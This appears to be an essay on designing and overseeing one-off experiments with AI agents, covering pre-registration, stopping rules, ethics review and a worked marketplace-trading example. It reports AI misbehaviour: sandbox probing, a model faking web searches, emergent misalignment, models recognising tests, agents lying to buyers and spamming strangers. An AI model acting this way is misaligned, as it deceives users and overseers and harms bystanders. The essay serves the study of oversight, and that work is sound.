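A team can learn more from one run by looking for a warning sign that is more common than failure. Suppose dangerous agents probe the limits of their sandbox in 60% of runs and safe ones in only 5%. If the team starts out 50% confident that its agent is safe, a run with no probing would raise that to about 70%. But the team has to define probing before the run. Otherwise, an engineer who sees a strange network request can dismiss it as a bug.

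### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

Some failures would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate the risk of such failures from history will therefore underestimate it. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that would have left nobody to observe them.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and each eruption has a 90% chance of ending humanity. People are much more likely to survive if there are few eruptions. Survivors should therefore expect to find eruptions in only about one period in 11, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

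Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Thomas argues that hardly anyone would survive for long in a world that dangerous, so long survival is evidence of a safer world. The two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency is a fair guide.

Suppose the geological record covers 22 periods and shows two eruptions, neither fatal. The chance of surviving both is 0.1 × 0.1 whether eruptions are common or rare, so survival gives no further evidence about the rate. The remaining evidence is like getting two heads in 22 coin tosses, which is about 5,000 times more likely if the chance of heads is one in 11 than if it is one in two.

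People who believe in the anthropic shadow sometimes compare history to a fishing net with six-inch holes, which would catch no small fish even if the pond were full of them. Thomas replies that the size of the holes doesn't normally depend on which fish are in the pond, whereas whether anyone survives depends on how dangerous the world is. Thomas criticizes Tegmark and Bostrom on similar grounds for correcting the collider safety case for this supposed bias.

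Thomas has the better argument, but surviving one run still gives little reassurance. Survival is strong evidence only against a danger that would probably have killed you. The essay *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* compares two worlds, one with a 1% chance of getting through the Cold War without nuclear extinction and one with a 90% chance. Surviving moves even odds to 90 to one in favour of the safer world. But a dangerous AI system that fails once in ten runs will usually get through its first run, just as a safe one would.

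Ordinary survivorship bias also remains. Someone who asks only surviving laboratories about their riskiest experiments will hear mostly about successes. A registry helps because it lists planned experiments, including those whose results never appeared.

### What to write down before the run

Suppose a laboratory wants to let a new agent trade for a week on an online marketplace. The users have agreed to deal with AI traders but have never met one. Afterwards they will be warier, so nobody can repeat the trial under the same conditions. The record might look like this:

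| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| **Predictions** | A 20% chance that the agent lies about an item's condition, and a 1% chance that it tries to get a user's password |
| **Warning signs** | A false statement in more than one message in 500, or any attempt to open a second account |
| **Stopping rules** | Pause if users lose more than $500 in total; end the trial if the agent tries to get a password |
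| **Who may stop it** | Anyone on watch, or the marketplace; only an outside reviewer may restart it |
| **Data to save** | Every message and action, the exact instructions, a copy of the model, and the week's prices |

The team should also say what it hopes to claim and how it will choose the agent's tasks, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends for evaluations. Each prediction needs a probability, because a prediction like "the agent might lie" is consistent with any outcome. One run can test many predictions, although they may all fail for the same reason.

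OpenAI has tried this with the release of a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways. They gave the model the openings of old conversations and counted the bad replies. The predictions were more accurate than those from OpenAI's usual test prompts, but overall they were no better than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model.

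The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2. Because they had fixed the predictions and the scoring method before looking at the outcomes, they couldn't quietly drop the failure. However, they had updated their method after the release, so these exact forecasts couldn't have informed the decision to release the model.

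Stopping rules are meant to limit false positives and harm. If a treatment does nothing and researchers check the data five times, planning to stop at the first significant result, their chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the decision to stop should depend on safety and cost as well as statistical certainty.

Stopping early is a greater loss when there is no second run. One of the two successful heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's later group ended early because the treatment was working, so it could not show whether the treatment also saved lives. False alarms can cause the same kind of loss. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each hour has an 82% chance of interrupting a safe week-long trial at least once. That is a reason to pause at the first alarm and end the trial only if someone confirms the alarm.

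The people running the experiment will be the most reluctant to give up their only chance to run it. Many large drug trials therefore have an outside committee that sees the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping. The decision to stop should not depend on the agent either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that AI agents rarely stopped searching even when they judged the evidence they were getting to be useless.

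Saved data are the closest thing later researchers will have to a second run. Vaccaro recommends keeping raw outputs, full prompts and the exact model version, because a company may change a model without changing its name. In the marketplace trial, the data would include strangers' messages, so the laboratory would also have to say who could read them and for how long.

### Recording surprise

A result can seem obvious once everyone knows it. When Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, the models began to misbehave much more widely, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. A model asked which historical figures to invite to dinner might choose leading Nazis.

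Before publishing, Owain Evans and his colleagues showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to remarks by Evans quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*. When people online then said they had expected the finding, Evans could point to the survey.

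Evans described it to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as a "little survey". The survey asked for ratings of surprise, which are cruder than probabilities. It also came after the experiment, and it recorded what outsiders expected rather than what the team had predicted. A team with one run could ask outsiders and AI models for probabilities beforehand. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had to exclude studies whose results might already have been available to the models, but a team asking before its experiment would avoid this problem because the results wouldn't exist yet.

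The survey showed that the finding was unexpected, not that it was robust. In an interview with AXRP (2025), Evans discussed misalignment rates of about 6% on pre-registered questions and 20% on questions selected for producing bad answers. Other researchers have since found the effect in three model families, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. But *Position* (2026) reports similar rates, of about 5% to 6%, after training on harmless data about people's tastes.

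*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but that this was largely due to the length of the answers in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the measured rate also depends on which AI judge scores the answers, where researchers set the cut-off and which questions they ask. Researchers could discover all this because they could repeat the experiment, but a team with only one run has to choose its measures well the first time.

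### Where pre-registration falls short

Evans told AXRP that his team found emergent misalignment by accident, while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. A rule against unplanned analysis would have been a mistake there. Vaccaro would let researchers explore freely as long as they label the findings as exploratory and confirm them in a new study. When no new study is possible, a team can set aside half its records unread, form ideas from the other half and test them on the unread half. This catches patterns that are only noise. It can't show whether another run would have gone the same way, because both halves come from the same run.

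Plans also do little if nobody checks whether researchers followed them. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with their registered plans and reported in 2019 that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI conferences and journals did not require pre-registration as of 2025, and that researchers in other fields recommend it although it can make projects longer and more stressful.

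Some AI researchers use "pre-registered" loosely. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) calls its predictions pre-registered but says that the only proof is in the project's own time-stamped files. A visible record of changes helps. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* discloses that one amendment was added after a hypothesis failed, so readers can give that amendment less weight.

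Publishing a plan can create a problem that medicine doesn't have, because a later model could read the plan in training and learn which actions testers treat as warnings and how they watch for them. An agent with web access might find the plan during the experiment. Nobody has shown that a leaked plan changed a model's behaviour, but models are already good at spotting tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it recognised at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests and mistook about 5% of real conversations for tests.

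A team can keep its plan secret until after the run and still prove that it wrote the plan beforehand. It can publish a *hash*, a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters a single letter. Nobody can work out the plan from a well-made hash, but once the team releases the plan, anyone can check that it matches. A dishonest team could publish hashes of several plans and reveal only the one that fits the results, so an outside registrar should hold the full text. A few critics should still read the plan in confidence before the run.

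### The case for hostile replication

A team can follow its pre-registered plan exactly and still run a bad test. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that anyone making a major safety claim should have an independent team try to break it. This team would start by assuming the claim is false, whereas reviewers mostly check whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusion. Navaie thinks AI safety needs this more than most fields, because a model may hide its faults during a test and some failures would be irreversible.

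Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. By Navaie's calculation, the true rate could still be as high as 27.8%, and nobody else has checked the coding. In a separate audit of eight influential papers, Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the published scores give three of the four groups partial credit or close to it. Such checks are probably uncommon, but 18 papers are too few to establish how uncommon.

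The proposed duties increase with the stakes. Exploratory work would need little more than clear labels on conjectures, while claims used to justify releasing a model would need the full set of checks. A lottery would select some claims for independent testing, so that laboratories couldn't choose which ones are tested. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets on this testing.

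Nobody can replicate an experiment that allows only one run, but a hostile team can do much of its checking beforehand. It can repeat the smaller trials behind the predictions, try to get past the monitor and write down rival predictions. Suppose the laboratory gives a 1% chance that its trading agent will try to get a password during the week-long run, and the critics say 30%. An attempt would favour the critics' prediction by 30 to one, but a week without one would favour the laboratory's by only 1.4 to one. If the agent makes no attempt, the two sides will still disagree almost as much as before, so the laboratory needs to hear the critics while it can still change the design.

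## What steps should the deliberation follow?

The order of the discussion matters because critics can improve a design only if they see it before the team settles it. Ethicists have written much more about what the discussion should cover than about who should do what, and when.

### Sixteen conditions

In a 1983 textbook, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued that engineers experiment on the public and should therefore obtain informed consent. Van de Poel agrees that introducing a new technology is an experiment, but rejects consent as the only test. Like Hansson, he objects that engineers often can't identify everyone at risk and that each person would have a veto. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because each patient bears a separate risk. The same is true of nanoparticles in sunscreen, but a person can't opt out of the risk of a nuclear meltdown if their neighbours accept it.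 People also can't give informed consent to a danger that nobody knows about yet.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent for everyone. If the group must be unanimous, one member can still block the experiment. Van de Poel doubts that approval by a majority would still be informed consent. He accepts collective approval as a substitute, but adds protections so that a majority can't simply sacrifice a few people.

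To find those protections, van de Poel matched the rules in the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule to four principles of medical ethics, then adapted them to technology. The result is sixteen conditions:

- **Avoiding harm:** (1) try other reasonable ways to learn about the risks and benefits first; (2) monitor the data and risks while protecting privacy; (3) be able and willing to adapt or stop; (4) contain the risks as far as reasonably possible; (5) scale up deliberately; (6) stay flexible and avoid locking society in to the technology; (7) don't weaken society's ability to cope with surprises.
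- **Doing good:** (8) have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits; (9) settle who is responsible for each task, from setting up the experiment to stopping it.
- **Respecting autonomy:** (10) inform the subjects; (11) get approval from a democratically legitimate body; (12) give subjects influence over the experiment; (13) let them withdraw.
- **Justice:** (14) leave out vulnerable people, or make sure they get extra protection or particular benefits; (15) share the hazards and benefits fairly; (16) keep harm reversible or, where that is impossible, compensate for it.

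Condition 8 does not require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because people rarely know enough about a new technology to compare them. That is realistic, but an experiment with a modest benefit and a small chance of catastrophe could meet the condition. Van de Poel also does not rank the sixteen conditions and allows stronger moral reasons to override any of them, so two committees could apply them all and reach opposite decisions.

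### Who does what, and at which stage?

*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (2025), by Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, including van de Poel, turns the conditions into four procedures for trials of AI in education. The procedures become stricter as the AI takes over more of the teacher's work, which is rated on a six-level scale. At level 2, the AI offers information to a teacher who keeps full control, while at level 6 the AI controls everything.

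| Procedure | Who carries it out | How it depends on automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Test gradually**, from a prototype to a field trial to a trial with a representative sample | Researchers, checked by an ethics committee | Recommended at levels 2 and 3, required from level 4 |
| **Look for side effects** | Researchers, with reports from teachers and learners | From level 4, researchers must actively ask about problems |
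| **Pre-register** how the AI should work, who is responsible and when to stop | Researchers | The same from level 2 to level 6 |
| **Provide democratic oversight** | An ethics committee and a council of students and staff | From level 3, either may refer the trial to a public committee; at level 6, referral is compulsory |

The public committee copies an American arrangement for biological hazards, in which a local committee can refer a high-risk proposal to a national body that holds public hearings. Existing ethics committees could handle the other three procedures, but somebody would have to create the public committee.

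Dekker and colleagues have not tested the procedures on real trials. They admit that the automation scale is crude but defend it because it tracks who is responsible. But it is a poor measure of danger. A fully automated spelling game would have to go before the public committee, while software that advises teachers which children should repeat a year would not.

A team also has to choose between possible tests. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, express the choice as a sum:

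value of a test = expected information − expected ethical harm − expected cost

Gupta and colleagues don't expect teams to calculate this exactly. People disagree about what counts as harm, and an average can hide that one small group bears all of it. Teams can also talk themselves into ignoring a definite harm today for a vague benefit later. Gupta and colleagues therefore want outside boards to review any tests on people who have not consented, before the tests begin.

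### Could a safer study answer the question?

Suppose a research group wants to let 400 AI agents buy and sell second-hand goods on an open online market for a month, negotiating with ordinary users. In the first draft of its plan, the group states only that it will observe how agents behave among real people.

The group has to *state the question*, preferably one whose answer would change somebody's decision. It asks whether agents lie more about their goods when they compete with many other agents, because the market's owner must decide how many agents to admit. The group can recognise a lie only if it knows the true condition of each item, so the agents will sell only goods that the group owns and has inspected, and they will no longer buy anything. Vaccaro has proposed a template for recording such plans and wants conferences, journals and funders to make it standard.

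The group then has to ask *whether a safer study would answer the question*. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which agents for customers deal with agents for businesses, using invented data. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. The agents also did much worse as the market grew. The software is free, and the group can run all 400 agents in it without risk to anyone, but simulated customers may not react to a lie as people would.

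A closed market with volunteers is more realistic. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the deals from only one, so it could compare models on the same goods. But AI agents represented both sides, and the owners were colleagues with reason to be nice to one another. The research group instead recruits 100 paid strangers to bargain with its agents directly.

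These studies make the open trial harder to justify. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the open trial would provide 100 units of information, do 60 units of harm and cost 10. Its value would be 100 − 60 − 10, or 30, so it looks worthwhile. But if the safer studies have already provided 60 of the 100 units of information, the open trial adds only 40, and its value falls to 40 − 60 − 10, or −30. The group must then either forgo the open trial or redesign it so that the expected harm is below 30.

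A good result in the closed market would not prove that the open one is safe. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay through user studies and stress tests before releasing it on Twitter in 2016. It withdrew Tay within 24 hours, after users exploited a weakness that the tests had missed.

### Who could be hurt, and could anyone undo it?

To *name everyone exposed*, the group has to consider everyone the agents could reach as well as the people they are supposed to deal with. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One found the programmer Rob Pike's email address and sent him a thank-you message, which made him furious. Willison (2025) reports in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* that agents in the project had earlier sent about 300 emails to charities and journalists in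 two weeks, though they had made up most of the addresses. The organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and one organiser admitted that they probably should have done so sooner.

The group's list includes buyers, human sellers who may lose customers, the market's complaints staff and anyone with an email address. The group therefore removes the agents' email accounts and web browsers. The agents can use only the market's message system, and only to answer people who write to them first.

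*Sorting the effects into reversible and irreversible ones* leads to more changes.

| Possible effect | Can anyone undo it? | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **A buyer pays too much** | Yes | The market holds each payment for 14 days and refunds it on request |
| **A faulty heater burns somebody** | No | The agents sell only furniture and books |
| **A buyer reveals something private** | Not once it has spread | Software removes personal details before an agent reads the message |
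| **A human seller loses a sale** | No, though the group could pay compensation | The agents may post at most 5% of the listings |
| **Users stop trusting sellers** | Perhaps not for years | The trial takes place in one city |

Limiting the trial to one city also preserves the chance of a second experiment, because users elsewhere will not yet have experienced a market full of agents.

Then *outsiders attack the safety argument*. The group has argued that losses will be small because no item will cost more than $50. The critics point out that if 400 agents each sell five items a day at that price, they will take $3 million in 30 days. The agents also all run on the same model, so if one discovers a profitable trick, the others probably will too. In response, the group agrees that the market will never hold more than $10,000 of buyers' money at once during the trial.

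The critics also plant 100 false descriptions in the closed market, and the group's monitoring software misses 30. The group stops relying on the software alone and arranges for every buyer to see its inspection report before paying. Agents can still lie, and the researchers can still count the lies, but buyers will already know the truth.

### Who has to agree?

The group must now *decide whose agreement it needs*. According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), such a study may have to satisfy research ethics, data-protection law, rules for online platforms and the platform's own terms of service. One permission can't replace another, so the group can't rely on a university board to authorise a breach of the market's terms, or on the market's owner to consent for its users.

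The group labels every agent as an AI and asks buyers for consent before the first message. It can't give every rival seller a veto, so it consults a panel of rival sellers and changes the plan where they find a problem. Because no human approves each sale, the trial resembles level 6 in Dekker and colleagues' scheme and would have to go before a public committee. No such committee is available, so the group asks an independent panel that includes residents chosen by lot to review the trial, and promises to accept a refusal.

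At this point some of the researchers propose removing the labels and giving the agents human names and life stories, because buyers who know they are dealing with an AI may bargain differently.

The panel refuses because the group can learn most of what it wants to know about how agents behave without deceiving buyers, and because nobody can consent to an experiment they don't know about. Secrecy wouldn't guarantee natural behaviour either. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the halted Reddit experiment, reports that forum members doubted that the researchers could tell whether the AI accounts had been arguing with people or with other bots. The paper suggests that future guidelines may need to include consulting the community, disclosing AI authorship and banning impersonation.

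The panel does let the group wait until the end to tell buyers whether they were in a crowded or a quiet part of the market. This is a smaller secret, like the one Anthropic kept from its volunteers, who knew they were in an experiment but not which model represented them in each market.

### Starting, stopping and expiring

The group *breaks the trial into stages*. In the first stage, four agents trade for three days, and then everyone waits two weeks, because a buyer may not discover a problem until the parcel arrives. An outside reviewer must approve each larger stage.

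Four agents are too few to show what happens in a crowd, but the group can create one with far fewer than 400. The original plan had 400 agents selling ten types of goods, or about 40 per type. The group can create the same competition by having 40 agents sell chairs, then compare them with four that sell books. In the second week, it swaps the goods between the two sets of agents to check that the goods didn't cause the difference. The largest stage now involves 44 agents for two weeks.

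The group also *decides in advance what would stop the trial*. Waiting for complaints would not be enough, because participants in Project Deal rated two models' deals almost equally fair even though the stronger model sold the same items for an average of $3.64 more than the weaker one. The group will therefore compare prices every day and telephone a random sample of buyers. It will pause the trial if the agents charge over 20% more than human sellers for similar goods, and end it if an agent asks for payment outside the market. Staff will then complete or refund any open deals.

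Finally, the group *sets a date on which approval lapses*. OHRP's *Continuing Review Guidance* (2010), from the American office that oversees research on human subjects, describes the rule in medicine. If a board has not renewed its approval by the deadline, the approval "expires automatically", with no grace period. The research must then stop unless continuing is in the best interests of people already enrolled. The group's approval lasts 60 days. After that, the agents can't make new deals, though staff can still send refunds.

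Approval also lapses if the group changes the model, gives the agents a new tool or finds that they have become much more persuasive in a standard bargaining test. An expiry date alone would not have prevented the outdated judgement about internet access that AISI admitted to in 2026. Urgent security fixes don't have to wait for approval, as under the American rules.

When a board renews a study, OHRP advises it to presume that the research still meets the criteria and to look for new information that suggests otherwise. That presumption is reasonable for a drug whose chemistry hasn't changed, but with a more capable model, the group should have to show that its old safety argument still holds.

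### Which steps have people already used?

| Step | Record of use |
|---|---|
| **State the question** | Common in drug trials; Vaccaro's template for AI agents is a proposal |
| **Look for a safer study** | An old rule in medicine; Microsoft and Anthropic have both built safer markets |
| **Name everyone exposed** | Usual for subjects, much less so for bystanders |
| **Sort effects by reversibility** | European law has required reversible decisions in some AI tests since August 2026 |
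| **Have outsiders attack the safety argument** | Mostly proposed, for colliders and for AI |
| **Decide who must agree** | Review boards have decades of experience; a public committee for AI trials is a proposal |
| **Work in stages** | Routine in drug trials |
| **Fix what would stop it** | Routine in large drug trials |
| **Let approval lapse** | Routine by date; lapse after a change in ability is a proposal |

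Some AI researchers already combine several of these steps. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an AI system that designs and runs psychology experiments on people. The system could have recruited participants by itself, but the researchers obtained approval from an ethics committee, limited the system to approved tools, and had a person check the first study before launching it for 288 participants. Nobody has tested all nine steps together, and the long use of a step doesn't prove that it prevents harm.

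### Ritual and cost

A procedure like this can become a formality. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their plans, though they needn't choose the least harmful option. Gupta and colleagues summarise complaints that the predictions are often inaccurate, that few people check them afterwards, that agencies misuse exemptions, and that reviews delay clean-energy projects. Van de Poel warns against treating his conditions as a checklist and wants people to use them as a basis for argument.

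The environmental example suggests two remedies. The panel must be able to refuse a proposal, and someone must later compare the group's predictions with what happened. Publishing how often review changes a plan would also help. If a panel has seen 50 proposals and altered none, its review is probably a formality. But a team can easily cheat this measure by putting something outrageous in its first draft and then removing it.

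Small groups may also worry about the burden of deliberation. Dekker and colleagues concede that their procedures may deter researchers as "yet another requirement". The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) reduces the burden for low-risk research by generally exempting studies eligible for expedited review from yearly renewal. Similarly, the market group could run its simulation after a colleague has read a one-page plan, and follow the full procedure only for the open trial.

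The open trial would still need critics, a monitor and staff to handle refunds. A group that can't pay for these can't run the trial safely, but if only large companies can pay, independent researchers couldn't check the companies' claims about their own agents. Funders could prevent this by including the cost of review in their grants and paying for a panel that many small groups share.
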